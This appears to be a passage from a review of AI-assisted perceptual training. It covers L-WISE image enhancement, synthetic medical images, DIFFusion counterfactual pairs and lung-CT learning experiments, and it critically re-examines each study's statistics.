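*x* is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and *δ* is the list of amounts to add to them. The size of *δ*, written ‖*δ*‖, is the square root of the sum of squares described above, and *ε* is the pixel budget. *L*ₜ is the true-class logit. *C* is the set of categories, and |*C*| is the number of categories. The sum Σ runs over all the wrong categories, and *L*_c is the logit for wrong category *c*. *α* sets how much weight the program gives to lowering the wrong categories' logits. Talbot and colleagues set it to 0 for the animal photographs and to 1 when they trained novices. With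 four categories and *α* = 1, the program maximises the true-class logit minus the average of the other three.

No formula gives the best *δ*, so the program searches for it by gradient ascent. It calculates whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the quantity, and how steeply. It then moves all the values a short step in the direction that raises the quantity, shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. For a budget of 8 it takes 16 steps. In pictures of one species of moth, this enlarged the spot on each wing, and in a picture of melanoma it made the irregular border and the mixture of colours more prominent.

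People named the animal correctly in 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those enhanced with a budget of 20, and accuracy rose most on the hardest photographs. Standard tools for adjusting light and contrast had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more. However, enhancement is useful only in training, because the program must be given the right category before it can enhance a photograph. A doctor could not use it on a patient she had not yet diagnosed, and if the category were wrong, the program would make the picture more misleading.

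### Fading the help

Talbot and colleagues taught novices to tell apart four similar species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion (benign moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis), or two kinds of growth in the colon, one harmless and one precancerous. For each task, they first gave a network further adversarial training on images of that kind. The moths and skin lesions had invented labels, such as "Ajax" and "Leda", so that nobody could use the names to guess the answers.

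In each task, participants saw 128 training pictures in eight blocks of 16 and were told the right answer after each picture. The control group saw ordinary pictures chosen at random. The L-WISE group started with easy, enhanced pictures, and the program gradually phased out both the enhancement and the preference for easy pictures.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
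| Pixel budget *ε* | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest difficulty allowed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two blocks were the same kind of practice that the control group had throughout. Both groups then judged 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

The starting budget of 8 was a response to a failed pilot experiment with skin lesions, in which the budget started at 20 and fell linearly. Accuracy dropped suddenly once the enhancement stopped, and the trained group did not do significantly better than the control group on the test. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people had learned exaggerated features and could not find the subtler ones in real lesions.

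### Results on ordinary pictures

With the gentler schedule, the L-WISE group did better in all three tasks. Participants were recruited online. Most groups had about 30 people, but the control groups for moths and skin lesions had about 60. The colon accuracies below are averages of the rates for the two categories.

| Task | Chance | Control | L-WISE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 11.1 minutes instead of 14.0 |
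| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 10.5 minutes instead of 13.5 |
| Colon tissue | 50% | about 64% | 68% | 22% shorter |

Talbot and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 33–72%, which makes them sound larger than they are. The highest figure is for skin lesions and measures the increase in the margin above chance. The control group scored 13 points above chance (38 − 25) and the L-WISE group scored 22 points above it (47 − 25), an increase of about 70% (the difference from 72% is due to rounding). Accuracy itself was only nine points higher with L-WISE, and people trained with it still misjudged more than half of the lesions.

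The L-WISE group, for example, recognised 42% of melanomas and the control group 37%. "Melanoma" answers (given under an invented name) were right 39% of the time in the L-WISE group and 33% in the control group. Since a quarter of the test pictures were melanomas, these rates imply that the false-alarm rate was about 22% in the L-WISE group and 25% in the control group, and that *d*′ for melanoma was roughly 0.57 and 0.34 respectively. The groups were too small to establish a difference for any one category, but the averages differed in the same direction in all ten categories across the three tasks. This suggests that the L-WISE group told the categories apart better and was not just readier to give one of the answers.

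Ten minutes of practice can't make someone a dermatologist, but the comparison with the control group is fair. Both groups had the same number of trials, and L-WISE took less time. The test pictures were new and real, and nobody had help with them. Dropout may have biased the results, though probably against L-WISE. Of the 22 people who dropped out of the moth and skin experiments, 12 were in the control groups and only one had the full version of L-WISE. If those who dropped out were struggling most, their absence made the control groups look better than they should have.

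### Which parts of the method helped

L-WISE combines easier pictures, enhanced pictures and an easy-to-hard order. To separate their effects, Talbot and colleagues trained further groups on moths and skin lesions with parts of the method missing. The shuffled versions kept the same selection of pictures and any enhancements, but the first six blocks were in mixed order.

| Training | Moths: accuracy | Moths: minutes | Skin: accuracy | Skin: minutes |
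|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Enhancement, fading | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Enhancement, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Easier pictures, easy to hard | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easier pictures, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

Enhancing the images helped on its own, provided the enhancement was gradually reduced during training. People who saw enhanced lesions in mixed order did about as well as the control group. So altered images can teach something that carries over to real ones, and it seems to help if learners start with exaggerated images and move towards ordinary ones.

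The order made no such difference for the easier pictures. Shuffled pictures worked as well as ordered ones for skin lesions and significantly better for moths, although increasing difficulty gradually is standard teaching advice and was one of the motives for L-WISE. The pictures apparently helped because they were easier on average. This fits the hip X-ray study, in which people who practised only on hard cases fell behind. An easy picture probably shows the features of its category clearly and contains few distractions.

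Talbot's doctoral thesis, *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models* (2026), still gives some support to the conventional easy-to-hard order. Talbot simulated learners with simple models built on a network's features. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the sequence of pictures and kept the sequences from which the simulated learners learned most. These sequences came to use relatively easy pictures in order of increasing difficulty without any instruction to do so, much as in STRICT. People who trained on one such sequence of skin lesions became more accurate and quicker, and finished training sooner. For simulated learners that learned slowly, the best sequences contained easier pictures, so the right mixture may depend on the learner.

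Combining selection with enhancement added little. Full L-WISE had the highest average in both tasks and saved a little more time, but it was not significantly more accurate than fading enhancement or shuffled easy pictures alone. A teacher could therefore get most of the benefit by using a network to rank her existing pictures and showing more of the easy ones, without altering any. This would also be simpler to try on other material. The words of a computer program can't be changed by tiny amounts, as gradient ascent changes pixels, but a network could still rank code changes by difficulty if its scores matched the mistakes reviewers make. The L-WISE experiments tested this only for pictures.

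### What enhancement can distort

Pushing pictures towards a category can make them all look the same. With a high budget, enhanced moles turned into smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanoma, which tends to be asymmetrical with ragged edges. But ordinary moles vary widely, and a learner who had studied only the blobs might mistake a lumpy, harmless one for cancer. Choosing pictures by their logits carries a similar risk, because the easiest ones may all be of one similar kind.

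Gradient ascent can also add objects to an image or obscure real ones. In one enhanced photograph of an antelope, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground, and in another, the buffalo behind the antelope nearly vanished. An invented animal does little harm, but people could learn a false sign of disease from an invented feature in a medical image. Talbot and colleagues note that they might equally learn a true one, if the feature represents the category well.

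The network's training data limit what students can learn from its pictures. The skin pictures came from a collection that overwhelmingly shows pale skin. Melanoma often looks different on dark skin, and doctors' unfamiliarity with how it looks there already contributes to late diagnosis and more deaths. A network trained on this collection might enhance every melanoma picture to look more like melanoma on pale skin, and students would then learn this bias too. A test on more pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

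### A trial with pathology residents

The L-WISE experiments used online novices who trained for one short session and took the test straight away. Talbot's thesis reports a randomised trial with 147 doctors in their first weeks of training as pathologists, who practised on breast and prostate tissue and came back for later tests. Each case had four pictures at three magnifications. The doctors classified prostate cases as benign or malignant, and breast cases as benign, atypical or malignant. The main analysis covered the 121 doctors who completed the first test for at least one kind of tissue.

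Talbot changed how the enhancement worked. Residents judged ordinary pictures, and those in the AI group saw enhanced copies only after answering, with a button for switching back to the originals. The program made each copy in one large step of gradient ascent, which mostly strengthens patterns already in the picture and is less likely to add new ones. The AI group's cases also ran from easy to hard, but never exceeded the 60th percentile of difficulty. Both groups practised on 96 cases for each tissue, with the control group's chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy on tests without feedback.

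| Time of test | Prostate: control | Prostate: AI | Breast: control | Breast: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 69.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| After two to three weeks | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| After about two months | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 58.7% |

The AI group had the higher average on every test, but the pattern is hard to interpret. For prostate, the advantage was significant immediately after training but not two weeks later. For breast, it was significant only at two weeks. Talbot speculates that the AI's help made the prostate task too easy for the lesson to last, but brought the harder breast task down to a useful level. The breast control group also lost five points after the first test and then regained nearly four, with no further training in the study, so the residents' hospital work, or chance, could evidently shift these averages by almost as much as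 the AI did. The two-month results are weaker evidence about the original training, because the AI group had had an extra practice session by then. The time saving was clearer for prostate, where the AI group trained for an average of 8.6 minutes and the control group for 10.6.

A companion experiment with 446 members of the public compared the two kinds of help on the prostate task. Choosing easier training cases raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%, enhanced feedback raised them by 21%, and the two together raised them by 48%. Selection helped mostly on easy test cases. On hard ones, enhanced feedback alone did better than both ordinary practice and the combination, probably because selection limits the difficulty of the training images and enhancement has little to point out when a picture's features are already obvious. A course that leaves out the hardest cases may therefore raise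 the average score while neglecting the cases where a second opinion matters most.

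## Training on generated images: synthetic cases and altered pairs

L-WISE can only enhance existing images, but generative models can make new ones. Some produce synthetic cases, such as a retinal scan of a nonexistent patient. Others alter an image just enough to change its category, and the learner studies the two versions together as a counterfactual pair.

### Why teachers want synthetic cases

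A paediatrician may meet few children with any one rare genetic condition before she has to recognise it. Hospitals can't always share the pictures that would help her, because a face or a retinal scan can identify a patient. Synthetic pictures could ease both problems, and they let a teacher control what the learner sees. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* (Pesapane, D'Amelio and colleagues, 2025) describes showing trainees the same tumour in fatty breast tissue and in dense tissue, where it is harder to see.

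Hofmeijer, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial CT images can enhance variation of case images*, built a similar tool for chest scans. Their program uses a map of the body's outline, the soft and dense tissue, the lungs and any nodule to generate a realistic scan. If a teacher erases or moves the nodule on the map, the new scan changes to match. The researchers did not test whether anyone learned from these scans.

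Synthetic cases still require real ones, because the generator has to learn from a collection of real images. They also don't guarantee privacy. Pesapane and colleagues warn that a generator may reproduce a training image closely enough to identify the patient, so a hospital should compare the output with the originals before releasing it.

Most of the medical studies used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This makes the generated images look realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that a doctor could learn to recognize the disease from them.

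### A trial of synthetic retinal scans

*Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial comparing synthetic and real scans. Optical coherence tomography uses light to picture a cross-section of the retina. The researchers trained a GAN on about 108,000 public scans showing healthy retinas, abnormal new blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, or small deposits called drusen.

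Twenty medical students and 20 residents in ophthalmology then took a 30-minute course on their phones. Half of each group studied 48 real scans and the other half 48 synthetic ones, with 12 scans per category. Both versions included heat maps of the areas that a neural network had relied on. Everyone took three 50-question tests, one before the course, one five minutes after it and one a week later. The table gives their average scores out of 100, except for the 43.0 and the 93.0, which are medians.

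| Time of test | Students: synthetic | Students: real | Residents: synthetic | Residents: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.0 | 52.6 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| After five minutes | 84.0 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| After one week | 91.4 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in scores, improvement or time taken between training on synthetic scans and training on real ones, and concluded that the two were about equally effective. This is encouraging, especially since the improvement lasted a week. The paper specifies that the first test used real scans, but not whether the later tests did. If they did, people who had studied only synthetic scans learned to read real ones.

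However, a trial can be too small to detect a real difference. Peng and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an improvement of about eight points after training with synthetic scans, not to test whether the two kinds of scan work equally well. To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then check whether the whole confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, falls within that margin.

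At one week, the synthetic group averaged 92.3 and the real group 93.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the spread of the scores, is from 4.6 points worse with synthetic scans to 2.8 points better. The paper set no margin, but this interval would satisfy a margin of five points and not three.

Scores near the maximum also make differences look smaller than they are. The group trained on real scans got 6.8% of the questions wrong after a week. If synthetic scans were really 4.6 points worse, residents trained on them would get 11.4% wrong, which is about two-thirds more mistakes. Many of the residents had little room to improve on this test, so it was a weak measure of which scans taught them better.

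The students had more to learn, and five minutes after the course those who had studied synthetic scans were 7.6 points behind the others, a gap just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). They had started about ten points behind, so the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group of ten. A week later the two groups were level, although the course had ended. The students who had studied synthetic scans may have caught up by taking the tests, or the last test may have been easier.

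The paper's summary makes the full groups' starting scores look further apart than they were. It gives a median of 80 for the synthetic group but a mean of 66 for the real group. The reported gains imply that the synthetic group's mean was roughly 64 to 67.

### Synthetic faces and mammograms

In *Recognition of Genetic Conditions After Learning With Images* (Waikel, Othman and colleagues, 2024), real photographs worked slightly better than synthetic ones for teaching paediatric residents to recognise Kabuki syndrome and Noonan syndrome, two rare genetic conditions that affect the face. The researchers trained their GAN on pictures of these and other conditions, but had found only 239 photographs of Kabuki syndrome and 278 of Noonan syndrome online.

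Every resident read a description of the typical face. One group had only the text, while the others also saw either five real photographs, five generated faces or five "transformation strips", in which an imaginary person's face gradually changes from unaffected to affected. All the residents then judged 20 images, 12 of which showed the syndrome. About 100 residents completed the test for each syndrome. The table gives their sensitivity, the percentage of affected faces they recognised.

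| Syndrome | Text only | Real photographs | Generated faces | Transformation strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabuki | 48.5% | 60.3% | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Noonan | 65.3% | 74.3% | 68.0% | 71.0% |

Specificity did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the pictures merely made residents more inclined to name the syndrome. All three kinds of picture helped with Kabuki syndrome, but for Noonan syndrome, only real photographs were significantly better than text.

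Waikel and colleagues also report that generated faces were not significantly worse than real photographs for Kabuki syndrome. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 0.87 times as high with generated faces, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.26. Real photographs gave a sensitivity of 60.3%, or odds of about 1.52. Multiplying these odds by 0.60 gives 0.91, or a sensitivity of 48%, the same as with text alone. Multiplying them by 1.26 gives a sensitivity of 66%. The result is therefore consistent with generated faces adding nothing to the text, and also with their teaching better than photographs. A separate comparison showed that residents who had seen generated faces did better than guessing.

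Pesapane and colleagues cite a randomised study of synthetic mammograms as evidence that training on generated images works. In *Simulation training in mammography with AI-generated images* (2024), Rangarajan, Manivannan and colleagues had 27 radiology residents practise with a tool that let them insert realistic cancers into mammograms and adjust features such as size and density. Another 23 residents did not use the tool. Practice significantly raised both sensitivity, by 7.4%, and overall accuracy, by 6.5%.

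However, the control group received no training, so an equal amount of practice on ordinary mammograms might have helped as much. The retinal trial's comparison was fairer because both groups took the same course.

### Looking real and being diagnostically right

A synthetic case has no real patient, so nobody can confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy or an operation. Its label records only which disease the image generator was supposed to draw. The best available check on a generated X-ray is to ask radiologists what they see. Generated code is easier to check, because a programmer can insert a fault into a working program and run it to confirm that it now fails.

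In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested five radiologists on real and generated chest X-rays. The generated ones came from a GAN that had learned to turn healthy X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a lung mass. The radiologists first tried to separate 55 generated X-rays from 48 real ones. They were right 66% of the time overall but caught only a little over half of the generated X-rays, not significantly better than guessing. Then they diagnosed 103 real X-rays and 103 generated ones, choosing among the three conditions and "no findings".

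| Condition | Correct on real X-rays | Correct on generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48% | 84% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61% | 81% |
| Lung mass | 39% | 25% |
| No findings | 89% | 82% |
| Average | 59% | 74% |

The generated X-rays were easier on average, but they had two opposite problems. One was that some signs, such as an enlarged heart, became too obvious. Myong and colleagues suggest that the GAN strengthened large, distinctive signs because they made the discriminator more likely to classify an image as real. A student who practised only on such images might overlook milder signs in real patients. L-WISE also exaggerates signs deliberately, but it gradually reduces the exaggeration before training ends.

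The radiologists recognised the supposed lung masses 25% of the time, as often as they would have by guessing among the four answers. The drop from 39% was not quite statistically significant, but many of these X-rays probably showed no recognisable mass. A student who marked one of them as healthy would be told she was wrong, and might start seeing tumours in normal lungs. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, while radiologists normally use at least 2,048 by 2,048. The low resolution made both sets harder to read, but it can't explain why the generated hearts were easier.

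Hofmeijer and colleagues tested realism more strictly by showing radiologists each original chest scan beside three artificial versions. These came from networks trained on the full collection of 39,803 images, on 2% of it, and on 0.3% of it. The radiologists picked the original 72% of the time and the best artificial version 22% of the time. They rarely picked the version from the 2% network, although it scored as high as the best one on a standard computer measure of similarity to the original. A teacher who relied on that measure could have accepted a poor generator. The best version also made a nodule look more solid than it was in the original, a small difference that could matter to someone learning to find faint nodules.

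Whether a synthetic image fools an expert also depends on its size and on the model that made it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?* describes a 2019 study in Zürich in which a GAN added suspicious lesions to mammograms or removed them. Radiologists could not tell the altered mammograms from the originals at low resolution but could easily do so at higher resolution. Pesapane and colleagues describe a 2020 study with much larger synthetic mammograms, in which only one of 117 readers could reliably identify them.

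Newer text-to-image models can generate a scan from a written description. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a study in which 182 radiologists spotted 91% of the generated X-rays but only 70% of the generated CT scans. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* adds that expertise in the relevant specialty helped them, but years of experience did not.

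Dataconomy quotes the researcher Tordjman on traces he found in some AI-generated X-rays, such as overly smooth bones, overly straight spines and overly uniform blood vessels. If a course combined real X-rays of healthy people with generated X-rays of disease, a student could score well by looking for smooth bones and then fail with real patients. Generating the healthy cases too, as Peng and colleagues did, removes this shortcut unless the traces differ between categories.

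General-purpose image generators have made more basic mistakes. In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues tested pictures of common skin conditions made by two OpenAI models. Viewers identified the intended condition in 25% of DALL-E 2's pictures and 57% of DALL-E 3's, compared with 72% of clinical photographs. Both models are now old, and the second did much better than the first, but a student who had studied from these pictures would often have learned the wrong appearance for a condition.

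Kooper-Johnson and colleagues also call for more inclusive training data. Like the network behind L-WISE, a generator trained mostly on images of pale skin will tend to reproduce that bias. One attraction of synthetic cases is that a teacher could request images of dark skin. But if few of the generator's training images show dark skin, it may only darken the skin around a rash that still looks as it would on a pale patient. Dermatologists who know how the disease looks on dark skin would have to check the results.

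### Keeping the case and changing the category

Two real patients differ in many ways unrelated to their disease, and a beginner can't tell which differences matter. A counterfactual pair is meant to differ only in the disease. To make one with a GAN, the program keeps the random numbers that determine an image's general appearance and changes only the category label. Waikel and colleagues made their transformation strips this way, also holding age and gender fixed. Residents who saw the strips recognised two or three percentage points more of the affected faces than residents who saw separate generated faces, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

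In *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to teach six pathology residents to tell a thyroid cancer from a low-risk growth, a distinction that even experienced pathologists find hard. After a standard lecture and a first test, they spent an hour with pairs of synthetic images, videos in which one type of tissue turned into the other, and a program for generating more examples. Their accuracy on images of real tumours rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. The second test used new cases, but the study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that the residents might have improved just by spending more time on the subject.

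To find pairs suitable for teaching, Dolezal and colleagues had a second neural network classify both images and kept a pair only if its classifications strongly matched both labels. This left 41% of 1,000 thyroid pairs and 26% of 1,000 breast cancer pairs. An expert then chose thyroid examples for the course. This check was necessary because two networks can agree on a pair that doesn't illustrate the disease. In a separate set of lung cancer images, some pairs that passed contained no tumour and differed only in the amount of dead tissue or in the surrounding tissue, which sometimes had an orange tint.

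### How DIFFusion alters a real picture

In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to alter real pictures. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. An embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the image should contain, guides this process. DIFFusion turns a picture of a monarch butterfly into one of a viceroy, a similar species, in three stages.

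It first inverts the photograph, which means finding the noise from which the model would have produced it. The program makes a series of increasingly noisy copies:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

Here *x*₀ is the original photograph, *x*ₜ is the copy at noise level *t*, and *ε* is fresh random noise. The number *a*ₜ shrinks as *t* grows, so later copies contain less of the photograph. For each level, the program then calculates the exact noise *z*ₜ that would take the model from one copy back to the next cleaner one:

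*z*ₜ = (*x*ₜ₋₁ − *μ*(*x*ₜ, *c*)) / *σ*ₜ

In this formula, *c* is the photograph's embedding, *μ*(*x*ₜ, *c*) is the model's estimate of the cleaner copy, and *σ*ₜ is the amount of randomness in that step. Together, the values of *z*ₜ preserve the details of this photograph, such as the butterfly's pose.

Next, the program shifts the embedding towards the other species. It averages the embeddings of many viceroys, subtracts the average for monarchs, and adds the difference, Δ*c*, to the embedding of the photograph:

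*ĉ* = *c* + *ω*Δ*c*

The number *ω* controls the strength of the change. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.6, 0.2) for monarchs and (0.4, 0.5) for viceroys. The difference would be (−0.2, 0.3). With *ω* = 1, a monarch at (0.7, 0.1) would move to (0.5, 0.4), which is more like a viceroy but differs from the viceroy average in the same way the original differed from the monarch average.

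Finally, the program runs the diffusion model again with the saved noise and the new embedding:

*x̂*ₜ₋₁ = *μ*(*x̂*ₜ, *ĉ*) + *σ*ₜ*z*ₜ

The hats mark the altered version. If *ω* is 0, this roughly reproduces the original photograph. Otherwise, the saved noise keeps the butterfly in place while the shifted embedding changes its markings. Starting the process partway through, from a less noisy copy, keeps the result closer to the original. To evaluate the method, Chiquier and colleagues tried ten edit strengths, from weakest to strongest, and kept the first that changed the class predicted by a group of image classifiers.

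The method works without matched pairs of photographs or a verbal description of the difference, and about 50 pictures per category were enough for most of the collections tested. In the altered butterfly images, it added the line that crosses a viceroy's wings. The researchers also applied it to simulated images of gas around black holes from two physical models, MAD and SANE. MAD images tend to have a more prominent bright ring, and SANE images have more uniform wisps of light.

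### What people learned from the altered pairs

Chiquier and colleagues tested DIFFusion on three groups of ten people. The first group studied ordinary, unpaired images of the two categories. The second watched videos of real images gradually turning into counterfactuals made by the best competing method, and the third watched similar videos made with DIFFusion. Everyone studied for three minutes, then classified 50 images, 25 from each category. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

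| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired images | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Videos from the competing method | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

These are large gains for three minutes of study. The competing videos worked no better than unpaired images, so watching one picture turn into another is evidently not enough. In the butterfly examples, the competing methods left out the line across the viceroy's wings, and a learner can't discover a feature the video doesn't show.

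The groups were too small to measure the benefit precisely. The averages and standard deviations imply 95% confidence intervals for the gain of roughly 2 to 22 percentage points for black holes and 9 to 43 for butterflies. Both exclude zero, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gains, but a gain of two points would hardly justify building the system. The test also came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

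The control condition was also weaker than those in studies of perceptual training. The first group looked at unpaired images but did not practise classifying them with feedback, whereas the students in the hip X-ray study did. The two methods might work well together, with a few counterfactual videos to show learners what to look for and ordinary practice to make them accurate.

### Earlier lessons with birds

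There is little evidence from other counterfactual lessons. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that only a handful of papers had tested counterfactual explanations of images on people. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran such a test with photographs of birds, without generating new images. Their program takes photographs of two species, divides a neural network's representation of each into a grid of 49 cells, and tries replacing each cell from the first bird with each cell from the second, which makes 2,401 possible swaps. It finds the swap that moves the network's classification furthest towards the second species, then highlights that area in both photographs to show where the distinguishing feature is, perhaps the beak.

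The learners were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session they practised on nine photographs of two bird species, labelled "Alpha" and "Bravo", and then classified five more from memory. After a mistake in practice, some were told only that they were wrong, some saw a heat map of one bird, and some saw the highlighted areas in both birds. The three groups scored 71.1%, 74.3% and 78.8% on the test.

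Counterfactuals scored higher than both plain feedback and heat maps, as one would hope, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The confidence level for the advantage over plain feedback was 87%, below the 95% researchers usually require. For the advantage over heat maps it was 51%, so two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, counterfactuals also scored higher than plain feedback, 72.4% to 61.7%.

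*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) improved Goyal and colleagues' method by favouring swaps between matching parts of the two birds, so that a wing would replace a wing and not a head. Twenty-five online workers learned to distinguish pairs of species, 155 pairs in all. The lesson blurred everything except the highlighted areas. With randomly chosen photographs, people taught with the new method scored 80.5% on the test, compared with 76.7% for those taught with the earlier method.

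The gap widened to 82.1% against 64.3% when the researchers picked photographs for which the new method matched the parts better. That selection favours their method, so the larger gap is weak evidence of how large its advantage usually is. The 64.3% score suggests that people can learn very little from badly matched pairs, since guessing would have given 50%. The experiment had no group that learned from ordinary photographs, so it did not test whether either kind of counterfactual was better than none.

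### When the edit changes the background

DIFFusion can fail in a way that a learner would not notice. Chiquier and colleagues used it on photographs of two grasses, squirreltail, which grows in dry places, and Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. When the program turned squirreltail into wild rye, it changed the surroundings more than the plant. The embeddings summarise the whole photograph, so the difference between the two species' average embeddings included the typical landscape as well as the shape of the grass. The calculation does not separate the features a botanist cares about from the rest.

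Different backgrounds don't always cause this problem. In dog photographs with jungle and desert backgrounds, the program turned dachshunds into corgis mainly by changing the dogs. Chiquier and colleagues think this worked because the two breeds look very different and stand out from their surroundings, while the grasses blend into theirs. If so, the method is least reliable for subtle differences between things that are hard to separate from their background. These are among the differences people most need help seeing.

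The usual measure of success, how often an edit changes a classifier's prediction, would not reveal the mistake, because a classifier trained on the same photographs may also rely on the landscape. A student who learned from these pairs that wild rye has a green background might do well on more photographs from the same collection, then fail to recognise the plant in a pot. Someone who already knows the two grasses could see the error by looking at a few pairs.

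## Learning diagnosis from an AI's labels and then working without it

Methods like L-WISE and DIFFusion prepare pictures for teaching. An easier way to learn from an AI system is to study its ordinary answers. A program that reads scans already gives a diagnosis and often points out the signs behind it, so a hospital that owns one could use it for training straight away. The code reviewer's assistant also produces labelled examples during normal use. But a learner who can see the answer may copy it and learn nothing.

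### Two experiments with lung scans

He and colleagues tested this in two preregistered hospital experiments, in which a total of 576 novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. The AI diagnosed 25 of the 30 test cases correctly. For each case, it also displayed seven named features that learners could look for in the scan themselves.

In the first experiment, 336 medical students trained on ten cases and then diagnosed the 30 test cases. Some had the AI's output during training and others did not. In each group, only some had it during the test. The table gives the average accuracy of the four resulting groups.

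| Training | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| With AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Training with the AI raised unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in 30. For students who had trained without the AI, having it during the test raised accuracy by 7.7 points, more than twice as much. However, the gain from training came from only ten cases, while the smallest training set in the main hip X-ray experiments had 200.

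The two groups that took the test without AI provide the clearest evidence of learning. Neither group could copy the AI's answers, and both had trained on ten cases, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

The scores with AI are harder to interpret. Among students who had the AI during the test, those who had also trained with it scored 5.8 points higher. They may have become better at judging its answers, or they may have accepted more of them. Accepting more could also have raised their scores, because a student who copied every answer would have scored 83.3%, which is above both groups' averages. Students in both groups must therefore sometimes have replaced a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one.

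Using AI in both training and testing raised accuracy by 13.5 points, somewhat more than the sum of the two separate effects (10.9 points). Perhaps the training taught students to read the AI's display in addition to the scan, which would help them only while they had the display.

### Learning while using the tool

The second experiment was closer to ordinary work because people learned while using the AI to diagnose cases. For the first 15 cases, one group saw the AI's full display, another saw a reduced display without the named features, and a control group had no help. All three groups then diagnosed cases 16–30 alone.

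| Help on cases 1–15 | Unaided accuracy on cases 16–30 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Reduced display, without named features | 82.4% |
| Full display | 87.7% |

People who had used the full display got about 13.2 of the last 15 cases right, compared with 11.7 in the control group. The control group had also worked through 15 earlier cases, so practice and familiarity with the scans do not explain the difference. Neither does copying, since the people who had used the display had no AI on the last 15 cases.

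The full display improved performance by 9.9 points and the reduced one by 4.6, so the named features accounted for roughly half of the improvement. If people had done better merely because working with an AI made them more attentive, both displays should have helped about equally. By contrast, arrows and descriptions of features made no difference when Marris and colleagues taught novices to grade fat in the liver. Named features may help more with lung cancer because there is often a particular spot to inspect, whereas fat can change the look of the whole liver.

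The trainer effect was about three times as large as in the first experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The control group's 77.8% is an average over the last 15 cases, while the first experiment's 67.8% is an average over all 30. The later cases may have been easier, and people had more practice by then. The second experiment also gave people AI help on 15 cases instead of ten. The comparisons within each experiment are sound, but they don't show that learning on the job is three times as effective as a separate training exercise.

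### Why people learned when they could have copied

He and colleagues offer two reasons why people learned from the AI instead of just relying on it. The scan stayed visible beside the AI's output, so people could check each named feature against the scan. The researchers also rewarded accuracy, which gave people a reason to take care.

The first reason is persuasive, because nobody can learn what a cancer looks like without looking at one. In the invented code-review example, the reviewer who lost skill had stopped reading the lines that her assistant left unmarked. People might also lose skill if a display hid the scan or let them approve a diagnosis without opening it. But everyone in these experiments could see the scan, so the experiments did not test how much seeing it mattered.

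The reward is a weaker explanation. A participant in the first experiment who always copied the AI would have got 25 of 30 answers right, more than either aided group averaged. A reward for accuracy therefore encourages people to study the scan only if they think they can improve on the AI or expect to lose access to it. Rewarding accuracy on occasional cases without AI might work better, since people couldn't copy its answers.

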